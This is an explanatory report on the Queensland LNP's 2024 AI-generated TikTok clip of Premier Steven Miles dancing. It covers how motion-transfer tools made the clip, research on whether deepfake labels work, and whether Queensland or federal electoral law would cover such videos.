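# The Queensland LNP's AI-generated video of Premier Steven Miles dancing (2024)

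## What did the video show, and how was it made?

In mid-July 2024 the Liberal National Party (LNP), then the opposition in the Australian state of Queensland, posted a 14-second TikTok video in which the state's premier, Steven Miles, appeared to dance to a pop song. Miles had never done the dance, and the party made the footage with generative AI, software that produces new images, sound or video. Miles called the post a dangerous turning point for democracy. The LNP replied that the video was clearly labelled and that Miles's own party had also used AI.

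A premier heads an Australian state government. Miles had been Queensland's premier only since December 2023, when he succeeded Annastacia Palaszczuk, but their party, the centre-left Australian Labor Party (Labor), had governed the state since 2015. Its main rival there is the LNP, a conservative party formed in 2008 when the state's Liberals and Nationals merged. The LNP's leader, David Crisafulli, ousted Miles as premier at the election of 26 October 2024, about 14 weeks after the clip went up. Polls had pointed to that result, and Miles was still trailing in the last week of the campaign as he sought a fourth term for Labor, according to The Daily Aus' podcast episode *Qld Premier Steven Miles' plan to keep his job*.

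Both leaders courted young voters on TikTok. According to Griffith University's *When it comes to political advertising, is AI ever OK* (2024), they used personal accounts to come across as ordinary Australians, mostly by doing domestic tasks such as cooking. Miles regularly posted about government policy, often while making a sandwich, according to Hollingworth's *Queensland Premier slams LNP’s deepfake TikTok video* (2024). The LNP's clip makes very little sense to viewers who don't know about these sandwich videos.

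### The clip

The song is "Closer", a 2008 hit by the American singer Ne-Yo, and Miles dances to it underneath a caption. Gould (2024), in *Queensland Premier Criticizes Opposition for AI-Generated Attack Ad on TikTok*, reproduced the caption in the first report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. It opens "POV: my rent is up $60 a week", moves on to a power bill that has risen 20 per cent, and ends "but the premier made a sandwich on TikTok". (POV stands for "point of view", a TikTok convention that puts the viewer in somebody's shoes, in this case a struggling renter's.)

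Miles does not speak in the clip, and the caption does not mention dancing. The claims a voter could check, about rent, power prices and sandwiches, are all in the written text. The fake footage serves to ridicule Miles and get people to stop scrolling.

The party captioned the video "Wrong priorities." and added a few hashtags, as shown in the post embedded in Çıtak (2024), *Technology invades politics with the AI Steven Miles deepfake video*. The TikTok's format was unusual, but its message was standard campaign material. In a speech to the state parliament, Crisafulli (2023), *Palaszczuk Labor Government, Performance*, said the LNP had "the right priorities for Queensland's future" and complained that Palaszczuk, then premier, had dismissed an LNP document as "the wrong priorities". Nine months later, the LNP used the phrase against Labor in the video's caption. The party returned to the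 theme in September, when an LNP member's speech, Frecklington (2024), *Miles Labor Government, Performance*, offered voters a choice between a "decade-old, tired Labor government" and a side with the right priorities.

The embedded post also credits its sound to a TikTok user with the Korean display name Kim Moi, rather than to Ne-Yo. The LNP seems to have used audio that was already circulating on the app, which is how dance trends there usually spread.

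The LNP used TikTok's option to mark uploads as AI-generated. The label read "Creator has labelled as AI-generated", in Hollingworth's transcription. *Dirty dancing* (2024), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the label was on the post and that the video itself carried no mark. Anyone who saved the video could have reposted it elsewhere without the label.

None of the early reports gives the exact day the video was posted. In a story dated Monday 22 July, Gould wrote that it was posted "last week", which means between 15 and 21 July. That story already included a written statement from Miles and a reply from an LNP spokesperson. On Tuesday 23 July, Miles spoke to reporters in person about the video and made his remark about a turning point for democracy, as Meacham reported for the news agency AAP in *Fake dancing premier video sparks call for tougher laws*.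 By then the video had nearly 30,000 views, according to The New Daily's *AI-generated video dangerous for democracy* (2024). That is a small audience in a state of more than five million people, and some of it presumably came from the news coverage.

The youth news site Pedestrian reported that the LNP later took the clip down. If so, the party probably removed it after the initial attention. In its statements on 22 and 23 July, the party defended the post and did not suggest it would withdraw it, and Çıtak could still embed the clip in an article dated 24 July.

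### How a photograph comes to dance

News reports correctly called the clip a deepfake, which is video, image or audio that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. UniSC's *Disinformation and deepfakes played a part in the US election*, by four Australian academics, uses much the same definition and lists the Miles clip as a humorous example. The definition does not cover ordinary editing. Labor had manipulated images of Scott Morrison, then prime minister, during the 2022 federal campaign, but Griffith University says the party used video editing tools, and treats the use of AI on a politician's "actual form" as new in 2024.

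*Experts warn of AI onslaught ahead of federal election* (Tariq, 2025) quotes TJ Thomson of RMIT University describing the Miles clip and others like it as "cheapfakes". Researchers usually reserve that term for fakes made without AI, such as a recording slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk. It therefore fits the Miles video only loosely, though it does convey how little work the video took to make.

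The technique was almost certainly motion transfer, which makes a person in a still photo copy the movements of someone in another video. In outline it goes like this:

1. The user supplies a picture of the person to animate. One is enough, and for a premier a web search will turn up hundreds.
2. The software separates the person from the background and builds a model of the body: where the head, shoulders, elbows, hips and knees are, and what the skin and clothing over them look like. A photo shows only one side of a person. The software has to guess the rest (the back of a jacket, say, or a hidden arm) from the footage of other people on which its developers trained it.
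3. The user chooses a driving video, here a recording of somebody else dancing. The software follows the dancer's body through the recording, keeps the movements and discards the dancer's appearance. At 30 frames a second, 14 seconds of dancing comes to 420 separate poses.
4. The software bends the model from step 2 into each of those poses and draws the result frame by frame, with plausible folds, shadows and hair. When the frames run in order, the person from the photo does the stranger's dance.

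The LNP is not known to have said which tool it used. Its spokesperson told reporters only that the party had created the post with AI, a tool "commonly used by many creators on this platform". Çıtak thought the tool was "likely" Viggle, a free app that had gone viral. Çıtak gave no evidence, but the guess is sensible because Viggle is designed to make still figures dance.

Viggle's descriptions of how its tool works match the outline above, but they are also advertising, and no independent account confirms them. According to Viggle's *AI video creator* page, users combine one image with one video, or with a ready-made template, to "transfer movement". Viggle describes its underlying model, JST-1, as a "video-3D foundation model" that understands physics, and says it combines a static character image with motion from a video in minutes.

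The 3D figure keeps a dancer's proportions the same from any angle. If software treats each frame as a flat picture, a dancer who turns around can come out with an arm that changes length or a face that slides. Viggle makes this case against its competitors, most of which use diffusion, a method that turns random noise into an image in stages and that the company says operates mainly on single frames. In the same sales text, Viggle promises that a newer version, V4, greatly reduces "shakiness" and handles flips and gymnastics better, so earlier versions evidently did shake. Even those would have easily handled a man dancing more or less on the spot for 14 seconds.

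Motion transfer needs only a person's likeness, because the mannerisms come from the driving video. Çıtak explains that users feed in existing videos or images of Miles so that the system can replicate "his likeness and mannerisms", but this is wrong about the mannerisms. The face, build and clothes in the LNP's clip are Miles's, but the movements are not. The software did not have to study how he moves or imitate his voice.

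This is also why almost anyone could have made the video. In The New Daily's *‘Appalling’: AI and deep fakes no longer off limits in Australian politics* (2024), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that fake photographs are as old as photography. But they used to take "some skill and sophistication" to make, he said, and now more people can make them. A writer at Pedestrian tested this by making dozens of similar clips in minutes.

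Viggle has since simplified the method. With a later model, Viggle-Animate, the user repaints one frame of the driving video and the software applies the change to the rest of the clip. Viggle says this requires neither a separate step for working out poses nor cutting figures out of backgrounds. The company now also offers to turn a single image into a 3D character ready to animate. Game studios used to do this by hand, fitting a digital skeleton inside the figure and attaching the skin to it. Viggle advertises that its newer JST-2 model skips both steps.

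### Two earlier fakes

Queensland had already seen a political deepfake during the October 2020 state election, which Labor won. Advance Australia, a right-wing lobby group, posted a fake press conference on Facebook in which Palaszczuk appeared to call the state "cooked" (Australian slang for ruined) and say she would understand if voters wanted to be rid of her Labor government. Gizmodo Australia thought the video was probably the country's first deepfake political advertisement, but considered it poorly made because the face was lifeless and oddly lit, even though the mouth matched the words.

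Advance Australia repeatedly labelled the footage as fake. The caption called it a "fake press conference from Pannastacia Alaszczuk", a strip across the picture described the speaker as "not the LABOR PREMIER OF QLD", and a closing graphic repeated the message. Unlike the LNP's label four years later, these warnings were part of the video, so any copy would have included them. Even so, Gizmodo Australia could not tell whether the advertisement complied with Facebook's policy on manipulated media, which banned synthetic video likely to mislead an average person about what somebody had said.

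The two videos differ in most other ways. The 2020 video showed a premier speaking invented lines, so the face had to match the speech. The 2024 clip animated a body and used a caption for its words. Advance Australia also spent between $7,000 and $8,000 promoting its video in Queenslanders' Facebook feeds, where it got between 900,000 and a million views at less than a cent each. That audience was at least thirty times the size of the one the LNP's clip had reached by 23 July. The 2020 video was crude and had warnings all over it, while the LNP's clip had much better pictures and was posted under a major party's name.

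Federal Labor had already posted a similar video in early June 2024. Its TikTok account showed an AI-made Peter Dutton, the federal opposition leader and an LNP member from Queensland, dancing. The New Daily describes the two clips as having "the same format", and UTS found that both carried the same kind of AI label, in the post rather than in the video itself. Labor used the caption to criticise Dutton for wanting Australia to adopt nuclear power. The LNP's spokesperson presumably had videos like this in mind when replying that Miles's own party had used AI, although Miles's federal colleagues ran that account, not his Queensland campaign.

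UTS dates the Dutton clip to 4 June, and some other accounts date it to 6 June. Pedestrian placed it after Dutton announced his nuclear policy, but he announced that on 19 June, later than both dates. AFP's *Australian opposition details plan for nuclear rollout if elected* (2024) reported that day on his plan for seven government-owned reactors on the sites of old coal-fired power stations. Dutton also promoted the policy to supporters that day in an email, *Australia's Energy Future* (Dutton, 2024).

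The confusion is understandable, because the argument over nuclear power had started long before the plan appeared. The Conversation's *Dutton goes nuclear, proposing seven government-owned generators* mentions that Dutton had put off an earlier announcement, once due before the federal budget. In *Press conference, Sydney, NSW*, a transcript published by the federal energy department, a Labor minister complained that the opposition had spent 22 months in "a conversation about nuclear" and demanded to know which towns would get the power plants. Labor's video, which came about a fortnight before Dutton gave the details, mocked a position he had held in public for most of two years.

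## Was it harmless satire or a dangerous step?

Miles conceded that the clip seemed harmless, but he worried about its effect on people's trust in video. On 23 July, in remarks that Meacham recorded, he told reporters that people have long known photographs can be doctored, but "we've been trained to believe what we see in video". He said that now that a political party was willing to attack an opponent with fake video, Queenslanders would have to be wary of what they saw on social media. If his argument is right, they would also have to doubt whatever that party posted.

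Miles also blamed Crisafulli personally. In a written statement published the day before, he called the clip "appalling and disgusting" and said the LNP leader had to explain "why he thinks this is OK", which he described as a test of Crisafulli's character. Gould wrote that the ABC approached both Crisafulli and the party for comment, and a party spokesperson replied. Miles then guaranteed that Queensland Labor would not use deepfake videos in its electoral advertising. The pledge did not cover federal Labor, which had already made a deepfake video of Dutton dancing.

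The LNP defended the clip as political messaging rather than as satire or a joke. Its spokesperson said that young Queenslanders faced higher rents and power prices under Labor, and that the post was "one way we can share that message". The party also pointed to the clip's AI label, the popularity of AI among TikTok creators and Labor's own use of it.

The point about TikTok creators is true but incomplete. In Griffith University's commentary, social media researcher Susan Grantham says TikTok's algorithm favours pop culture and current trends, so politicians who want an audience there have to package serious subjects as entertainment, which she calls "politainment". She also says short videos reach people who have not yet settled on a party. This explains why the LNP wanted a dance, but not why the dancer had to be a realistic copy of Miles, when a cartoon or an actor in a suit could have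 carried the same caption.

The reply that Labor had also used AI is a better criticism of Miles than of his argument. After the Dutton video, he could not credibly say the LNP had started this. But if the danger is that parties get used to faking their opponents, two such videos from opposite sides in about six weeks make that look more likely.

Miles's argument also has a weakness, because the clip did not fabricate any speech by him. In the UTS commentary, research fellow Michael Davis compared it with a video that Elon Musk shared on X the following week, which contained fabricated audio of Kamala Harris. Davis thought the Harris video was clearly a parody but could still mislead people about what she believed or had said. The Miles clip could not mislead viewers in that way, since anyone who took it for real would wrongly believe only that the premier had once danced to Ne-Yo. That is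 a small mistake, but it suited the LNP's message that Miles had the wrong priorities.

Davis called both the Miles and Dutton clips "pretty innocuous parodies", but he worried that they might make deepfakes a normal part of political advertising and that later ones would be less innocent. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank that wanted new laws on political advertising, feared "a race to the bottom" in which parties use fake content to ridicule their rivals.

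Grantham was less alarmed. She told Meacham that she did not condone AI-generated imagery in election campaigns, but thought it "a more positive step" that the LNP had used a disclaimer. She also warned that if parties cannot post AI content on official accounts, it may move to unofficial ones, which are harder to regulate and for which no party leader can be made to answer. Toby Walsh nevertheless wanted legal barriers, and wanted social media companies held to account. He told The New Daily that "unless you are in the room", you can't say for sure whether something is synthetic. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, said that any law must leave room for parody.

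In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered their subject. Only 11.6 per cent were "darkfakes", which are realistic and hostile, such as a fabricated scandal. "Foefakes", which attack a politician with an obviously fictional scene, such as an opponent turned into Darth Vader, made up 34.8 per cent. Most of the rest were flattering fantasies. The researchers warn that a blanket campaign against deepfakes would treat satire like a malicious attack, but they say the effects of unrealistic fakes need more study.

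The Miles clip is closest to a foefake, but it doesn't fit perfectly because it is more believable than a clip of a politician as Darth Vader. A premier who makes sandwiches on TikTok might well dance there too. Some viewers would have worked out from the caption and the party's name that the video was a send-up. For the others, the label was the only clear sign that the footage was fake, so the LNP's defence depends a good deal on how well labels work.

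### Does a label protect viewers?

Viewers might not see the LNP's label if someone copied the clip without it, and the label also depended on the party's honesty. Experts told Meacham that other fakes before the election might not be labelled. Grantham suggested that TikTok could make its labels more prominent. Zoe Hawkins, a technology policy specialist at the Australian National University, told The New Daily that compulsory labels on AI content in politics and advertising would be a good place to start.

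The video may still influence viewers who read the label. The clearest evidence comes from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), which reports three experiments. In the first, 75 of the 175 American participants saw a notice that a video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", then watched the one-minute clip, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. The other 100 watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then said whether Carter was guilty of a crime.

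Of the people who had read the warning, 53.3 per cent judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12 per cent of the comparison group. Some of the warned viewers may not have believed the notice, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 who agreed that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 53.8 per cent still relied on it to find Carter guilty. Warned viewers also thought him less suitable for public office than the comparison group did.

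Clear warnings reduced the influence of the fakes but left much of it in place. In the second experiment, with 275 Americans, 86.5 per cent of those who saw the fake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of it, against 47.1 per cent of those who got the specific warning. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a fake confession in which a vegan influencer admitted eating meat, and the warning reduced the figure from 87.5 to 56 per cent. Some of these groups had fewer than 40 people, so the exact percentages are rough, but the pattern was the same each time.

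Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same thing in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning made them less sure of the politician's guilt, but they were still surer of it than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and the convictions together only about halved the deepfake's effect.

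These warnings were much stronger than the LNP's label. In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, people saw a notice, alone on the screen for at least five seconds, that what followed was probably false. TikTok's label only describes how the creator made the video, and viewers have to notice it while the video plays. Spearing and colleagues think real labels may work less well than their warning did.

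Still, a fake dance is very different from a fake confession. A confession is evidence that someone did something, and the experimenters asked participants whether fictional characters had done what they confessed to. Participants had little other evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that putting a fake video inside a made-up story may have confused some people about what counted as evidence. They also say it is unclear whether findings about satirical deepfakes apply to serious ones, and findings about serious deepfakes may not apply to satire either. The Miles clip did not accuse him of a crime, and most adults in Queensland would already have had a view of their premier.

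The closest test of a labelled parody is *I know it's a deepfake* (Lu and Yuan, 2024). In its two experiments, 2,808 Americans watched deepfake parodies of politicians talking about climate change, only some of which opened with an AI disclaimer. The disclaimer significantly affected whether viewers understood the video and recognised it as parody. That understanding was linked to how much they enjoyed the video, mentally argued against it or discounted what it said. This result is more favourable to the LNP, although a disclaimer at the start of a video is harder to miss, and harder to lose when the video is copied, than one in the accompanying post.

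An attack ad can also work without anybody believing it, by making its target look ridiculous. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a test of this by Michael Hameleers and colleagues on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed a moderate Christian Democrat giving an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine footage, but they still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. *Beyond Credibility*, a separate experiment by Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler with 802 people, also found that a deepfake with little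 credibility could harm perceptions of a politician.

These results are more relevant to Miles, because Hameleers's team used real politicians and measured what people thought of them. But those fakes had the politicians say outrageous things, which offended their supporters most, while the LNP's video only showed Miles dancing. The damage had also largely faded by the end of the week, so a single video in July was unlikely to change many votes in October. A party that posted a new video every few days might have more effect, since Americans who saw the Pelosi fake twice thought even less of her.

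A label on the footage does not show whether the caption's claims about rent and power bills are true. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with written arguments about public policy. Of the participants who saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. That is reasonable, since a claim about rent is true or false whoever wrote it, but it means the LNP could be open about using AI without weakening its message.

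No published poll or experiment appears to have measured how the clip affected voters' opinions of Miles. Any effect would have been hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign, because the clip's early audience was small and the LNP already led in the polls.

### Can voters still trust real footage?

Miles's wider fear about video rests on his claim that people trust it more than other kinds of evidence. The research on this is mixed. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments from 2020 with 5,724 people, which found little evidence that deepfake videos were unusually good at fooling voters. People mostly doubted scandals that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the supporting evidence. But the deepfakes of 2020 were cruder than those of 2024. And even if fake video is no better than text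 at spreading a lie, real video can still be harder to explain away.

That second possibility matters for the liar's dividend, the advantage dishonest people gain when fakes are so common that they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Davis gave the liar's dividend as one reason to worry about deepfakes becoming normal in politics. A politician filmed taking a bribe, for example, could claim the footage was AI-generated.

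*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with 15,287 Americans, run between February 2021 and November 2022, to test whether such a lie works. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician making an embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented response calling the story fake. One version of this response said, in effect, that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's enemies.

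The lie worked against written reports. Support for the politician rose by about 0.2 standard deviations with either version, and in the first experiment the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The lie failed against video in three tests out of four, so Miles had a point that genuine footage held politicians to account in a way that written reports did not. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming enemies helped even against video. By then only 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22 per cent in early 2021. Schiff and colleagues list this as one possible reason for the change, along with the US elections that had just taken place.

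A newer and much smaller experiment suggests that video may be losing its advantage. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, real footage of an American politician slurring through a speech, supposedly drunk. Half then read the politician's apology, and the others read the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians who lied scored 4.4 and 4.1, while those who apologised scored about 3. Viewers who read the lie were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the footage.

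The gap looks large partly because the experiments used different comparisons. One compared the lie with an apology that admitted to being drunk at work, which would lower anybody's rating, while Schiff and colleagues compared the lie about video with saying nothing, so the two findings can both be true. Neither experiment tested the claim that Miles's argument most depends on, that watching a party's labelled fakes makes voters more willing to accept a lie about real footage.

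There is some evidence that warnings can do this kind of damage. In his written statement, Miles said the clip was a reminder not to believe what you see on social media. Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment tested a similarly general notice, which asked people only to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". It made viewers of a genuine confession less sure that Carter was guilty, though no more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such general warnings. Evan Ekin-Smyth, a spokesman for the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), similarly told The New Daily in 2024 that overstating the danger of AI can undermine public trust in all forms of communication. By that standard, the LNP's label, despite its faults, was a better warning than Miles's because it told people to doubt one particular video.

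## Did the video break any law, and would it now?

The LNP's video almost certainly broke no electoral law when the party posted it. Queensland's *Electoral Act 1992*, which governs state elections, requires a name and address on election material (section 181) and bans a few narrow kinds of falsehood (section 185). The Electoral Commission of Queensland (ECQ), which enforces both sections, lists "You can use AI for anything you want during an election" among the election myths on its website. Its correction, in *Election Facts*, is that the Act does not specifically deal with AI, but its ordinary rules cover AI-made material too.

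### Who approved it?

An authorisation statement gives the name and address of the person who approved election material. In 2024, section 181 required one only during the election period, which starts the day after the Governor issues the writ (the formal order for an election) and ends at 6pm on polling day. The Governor issued the writ on 1 October, according to the ECQ's *2024 State General Election*, so the period began on 2 October. The LNP posted its clip in mid-July, at least 73 days before the period began.

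In its April 2024 fact sheet, *Authorisation of election matter*, the Electoral Commission of Queensland (ECQ) told campaigners that it did not regulate authorisation outside the election period. If the LNP had posted the video in mid-October, during that period, it would have had to include a name and street address. The ECQ advised embedding these details in a video so that later viewers could see them. The maximum fine for omitting them was 20 penalty units for a person (roughly $3,200 at the time) and 85 for a corporation (roughly $13,700).

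If the video was still online on 2 October, a harder question might have been whether leaving it up counted as publishing it. If Pedestrian was right that the LNP took the clip down, the question may never have come up.

### Was it a false statement about a candidate?

Section 185 contains two offences that someone might try to apply to the video. One bans material likely to mislead people about how to vote, such as a leaflet with the wrong instructions for filling in a ballot paper. It applies only during the election period, and the clip had nothing to do with ballot papers.

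The other provision, section 185, looks more promising for a complainant. It says nobody may "knowingly publish a false statement of fact" about a candidate's personal character or conduct to affect that candidate's election. The ECQ's *Offences relating to electoral advertising* (2025) lists four things that an investigation must establish. The fact sheet is newer than the video, but Parliament has not amended section 185 since 2002, so the test is a fair guide to the law in 2024.

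1. **The material contained a false statement of fact, as opposed to an opinion.** Miles really had made sandwiches on TikTok, and "Wrong priorities." is an opinion. That leaves the dance. A realistic video with no label might amount to a claim that Miles had danced, although it is not obvious that moving pictures count as a "statement". The LNP's label makes such a claim very hard to find, because the party disclosed in the same post that the footage came from AI.
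2. **The statement was about the candidate's personal character or conduct, not their professional or public conduct.** Dancing to Ne-Yo is arguably personal. But the point of the post was that Miles was neglecting the cost of living, which is a criticism of him as premier. The figures for rent and power bills are not about Miles at all, so they would fall outside the offence even if the LNP had invented them.
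3. **The publisher meant to affect the election of that candidate.** An opposition party attacking a premier 14 weeks before polling day plainly wants votes. The LNP could still have replied that it was campaigning against a government across the whole state, and not against Miles in his own seat of Murrumba.
4. **The publisher knew the statement was false.** The LNP knew that the dance was fake, since it had made the video. That only helps a prosecutor who has already found a false statement.

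The ECQ needs all four, so the clip fails at the first step and probably at the second as well.

The fact sheet does not discuss timing, which is also a problem. The Act sets no period for the offence in section 185, but the offence must involve a "candidate". Under section 93, people become candidates when the returning officer displays the names of those properly nominated, after nominations close. In 2024 nominations closed at noon on 8 October, so in July Miles was not yet a candidate in this sense, although he was premier, a sitting member and certain to stand again. The Act also has a wider definition that includes sitting members and people who have announced that they are running, but it applies only to part 11, on donations and spending, and section 185 is in part 10.

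A court might read the word more broadly, to cover somebody who later nominated. But the plain wording has the odd result that an offence with no stated time limit could not apply until six days after the offence limited to the election period began to apply.

Even a strong case would have done little to help Miles before the vote. The ECQ warns that these investigations are unlikely to finish by election day. The maximum fine is 40 penalty units, which came to $6,676 in July 2025.

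### The same gap in federal law

Federal law would not have prohibited the video either. Section 329 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act bans material that is likely to mislead voters about casting a vote, and it covers only federal elections. In 1981 the High Court read the phrase narrowly, to mean the act of voting rather than the decision about whom to vote for. The *AEC Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* accepted that circulating AI-made content during an election period could be an offence under section 329 if the content was likely to mislead.

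The section might cover a fake like the robocall before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged Democrats to save their vote for November, but the video of Miles dancing is a different kind of fake.

Tom Rogers, then the Australian Electoral Commissioner, explained these limits to a Senate inquiry on 20 May 2024, two weeks before federal Labor's video of Dutton and about two months before the LNP's post. "Our legislative toolkit is very constrained," he said, as The Canberra Times reported in *AEC powerless to stop deepfake calls*. He said he would prefer that there be no misleading information, but that it was "currently lawful" if a party authorised it and only Parliament could change that, according to InnovationAus' *Australia not equipped to handle deepfake electoral threat*.

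Rogers was concerned about AI that misleads people about where, when or how to vote, or about whether the process is secure. He was not asking for the power to judge content that parties make with AI for their campaigns. iTnews reported, in *AEC checks Meta AI's handling of election questions*, that the commission did not want a role in policing political deepfakes. That is understandable, since it runs elections and needs every party's trust, but no other body had that role either.

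AAP's *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads* reported that he thought all AI-made election material should carry a clear warning, but did not propose a blanket ban. The AEC's *Opening Statement* (2024) to the inquiry listed other options, including compulsory watermarks, codes of practice for technology companies and voluntary codes of conduct for parties. The Senate committee later recommended voluntary codes on watermarking before the next federal election.

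None of this would have stopped the LNP, which had already labelled its clip. A compulsory watermark might have improved on the party's label if it was visible in the picture and survived copying.

### Would a truth in political advertising law have caught it?

Truth in political advertising laws penalise false or misleading claims of fact in political ads. The Australia Institute used the Miles video to argue for such a law in Queensland. "In Queensland, it is perfectly legal to lie in a political ad," Bill Browne said in the institute's *Queensland deepfake underscores need for truth in political advertising laws*. This is a slight exaggeration, since section 185 of the Electoral Act bans some personal lies about candidates, but it is true of nearly everything else that parties argue over. A party could invent a figure for its opponent's spending or misdescribe a policy without breaking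 the Act.

The institute pointed to such laws already working in South Australia, which has had one since the 1980s, and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which passed one in 2020. Both laws apply to ads that contain a purported statement of fact that is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent.

Even if Queensland had copied either law as it stood in 2024, that law would not have applied to the LNP's video. Both laws covered paid advertising, and the video was an ordinary post on TikTok, which does not accept paid political ads. The dance would also have been a weak basis for a complaint, because a party that labels footage as AI-generated is not claiming that the event happened. It fails the ECQ's first test for the same reason.

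The caption would be easier to challenge under a truth law, because rents and power prices are matters of fact and the law would cover false figures in paid ads. But "my rent is up $60 a week" is the complaint of an unnamed, probably imaginary tenant, so a regulator would struggle to prove it wrong.

So the clip was a poor example of what the proposed law would do. Browne's stronger argument was about future fakes, because other parties or activists might not label theirs. An unlabelled video of Miles announcing a tax he had never proposed would be a false claim of fact, and a South Australian-style law could cover it if it ran as a paid ad. Section 185 probably could not, even after nominations closed, because a premier's tax policy is public conduct.

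Miles refused to support such a law, even though he had called the clip dangerous for democracy and, as the institute noted, rank-and-file Queensland Labor members had proposed one. He promised that the state party would not use deepfakes, but this did not bind other parties, and Labor could abandon the promise at any time.

The usual objection is free speech. Politicians disagree about the facts as well as what to do about them, and a law that lets an official rule on those disputes during a campaign could chill legitimate argument. Two Coalition senators, James McGrath and Reynolds, took free speech as one of their starting points when they responded to the Senate inquiry's proposals on AI. Their *Dissenting report* described freedom of thought, belief, association and speech as fundamental to free elections. McGrath is an LNP senator from Queensland.

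Supporters reply that these laws cover only factual claims that can be checked, not opinions, predictions or insults. South Australian politicians have campaigned under one for decades and still run plenty of attack ads. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in 1995 against a challenge based on the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. The supporters' argument is persuasive for plain numerical falsehoods. It is less persuasive for satire, whose literal content is deliberately false, so a parody exception like the one Shoebridge wanted would matter.

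The federal Labor government tried to follow South Australia by introducing a bill in November 2024 against materially misleading factual claims in federal election material. The bill lapsed when Parliament was dissolved in March 2025 for the federal election. It would not have applied to a clip aimed at a Queensland state election.

### What would happen under today's law?

The Crisafulli LNP government has since changed Queensland's rule on authorisation. It introduced the Electoral Laws (Restoring Electoral Fairness) Amendment Bill in December 2025, and Parliament passed it on 10 February 2026. The Act requires authorisation statements for the 12 months before an ordinary general election, instead of roughly the last 26 days. The government said in its *Explanatory Notes* (2025) that voters should be able to consider who is responsible for a message as well as its content. Much of the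 public argument was about other parts of the bill, which took the vote from more prisoners and let property developers donate to state campaigns again.

A post 14 weeks before polling day falls well inside the new period. For the next general election, in October 2028, the period starts on 28 October 2027, according to the ECQ's *Election and disclosure guide for Registered Political Parties* (2026). A party could therefore need to name an authoriser for a similar video posted in July 2028, but would not for one about Crisafulli posted in December 2026. By-elections and early general elections keep the old rule, under which the requirement begins only after the writ is issued.

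It is unclear whether section 181 covers an unpaid TikTok post. The section applies to any "advertisement, handbill, pamphlet or notice" containing election matter, which means anything able or intended to influence a voter or affect the result. Publishing includes publishing on the internet, but the Act does not define "advertisement", so a party could argue that an ordinary post is not one unless somebody paid to promote it.

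That argument is probably wrong. Section 184, which makes newspapers print the word "advertisement" above certain articles, expressly applies to paid items. Section 181 has no such condition, which suggests that Parliament did not intend one. The ECQ also includes social media in its list and mentions no payment test. Its guidance is not law, and no court appears to have ruled on a case like this, but a campaign would be taking a risk if it assumed that an unpaid post is not an "advertisement".

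The LNP could have complied by adding one line of small type, without changing the footage of Miles dancing. The ECQ does not expect an authorisation statement on every post if the account's profile displays one prominently, but it says that material people can share should carry its own, preferably embedded in the image or video. If the full text does not fit, a link to a website that identifies the authoriser is enough. The authoriser's address can now be a post office box.

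This line would still have some value because an embedded name and address, unlike TikTok's AI label, would usually remain in any copy of the video. A viewer who saw the clip on another platform could then see which party was behind it, and might guess that the footage was fake. But the original appeared on the LNP's own account, so its first viewers already knew who had posted it. Some of them may not have known that the footage was fake, and the 2026 Act does not address that.

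Ministers nevertheless promoted the change as a measure for truth. When the bill was introduced, *Crisafulli Government restores fairness to electoral laws* (2025), a government press release, said authorisations would "enhance truth in political advertising". After it passed, *Crisafulli Government delivers election commitment with electoral reforms* (2026) promised "more accountability and truth in political campaigning". Both releases came from the attorney-general, Deb Frecklington, who gave the "right priorities" speech during the 2024 campaign.

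The authorisation requirement in section 181 can fairly be described as an accountability measure, because a named person may think twice before approving a lie, and journalists and opponents know whom to ask about it. But no official has to check whether the ad is accurate, and a false claim complies with section 181 if it carries a correct name and address. The ECQ does not regulate the content of political advertising beyond authorisation and the offences in section 185, which the 2026 Act did not change.

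AI hardly came up in the debate about this part of the bill. The Queensland Parliament committee's report on the *Electoral Laws (Restoring Electoral Fairness) Amendment Bill 2025* (2026) discusses authorisation mainly in terms of post office boxes. Some people who wrote to the committee feared that the boxes would make anonymous or misleading campaigning easier, while others supported them so that candidates would not have to publish their home addresses. The justice department replied that the authoriser's name would still have to appear.

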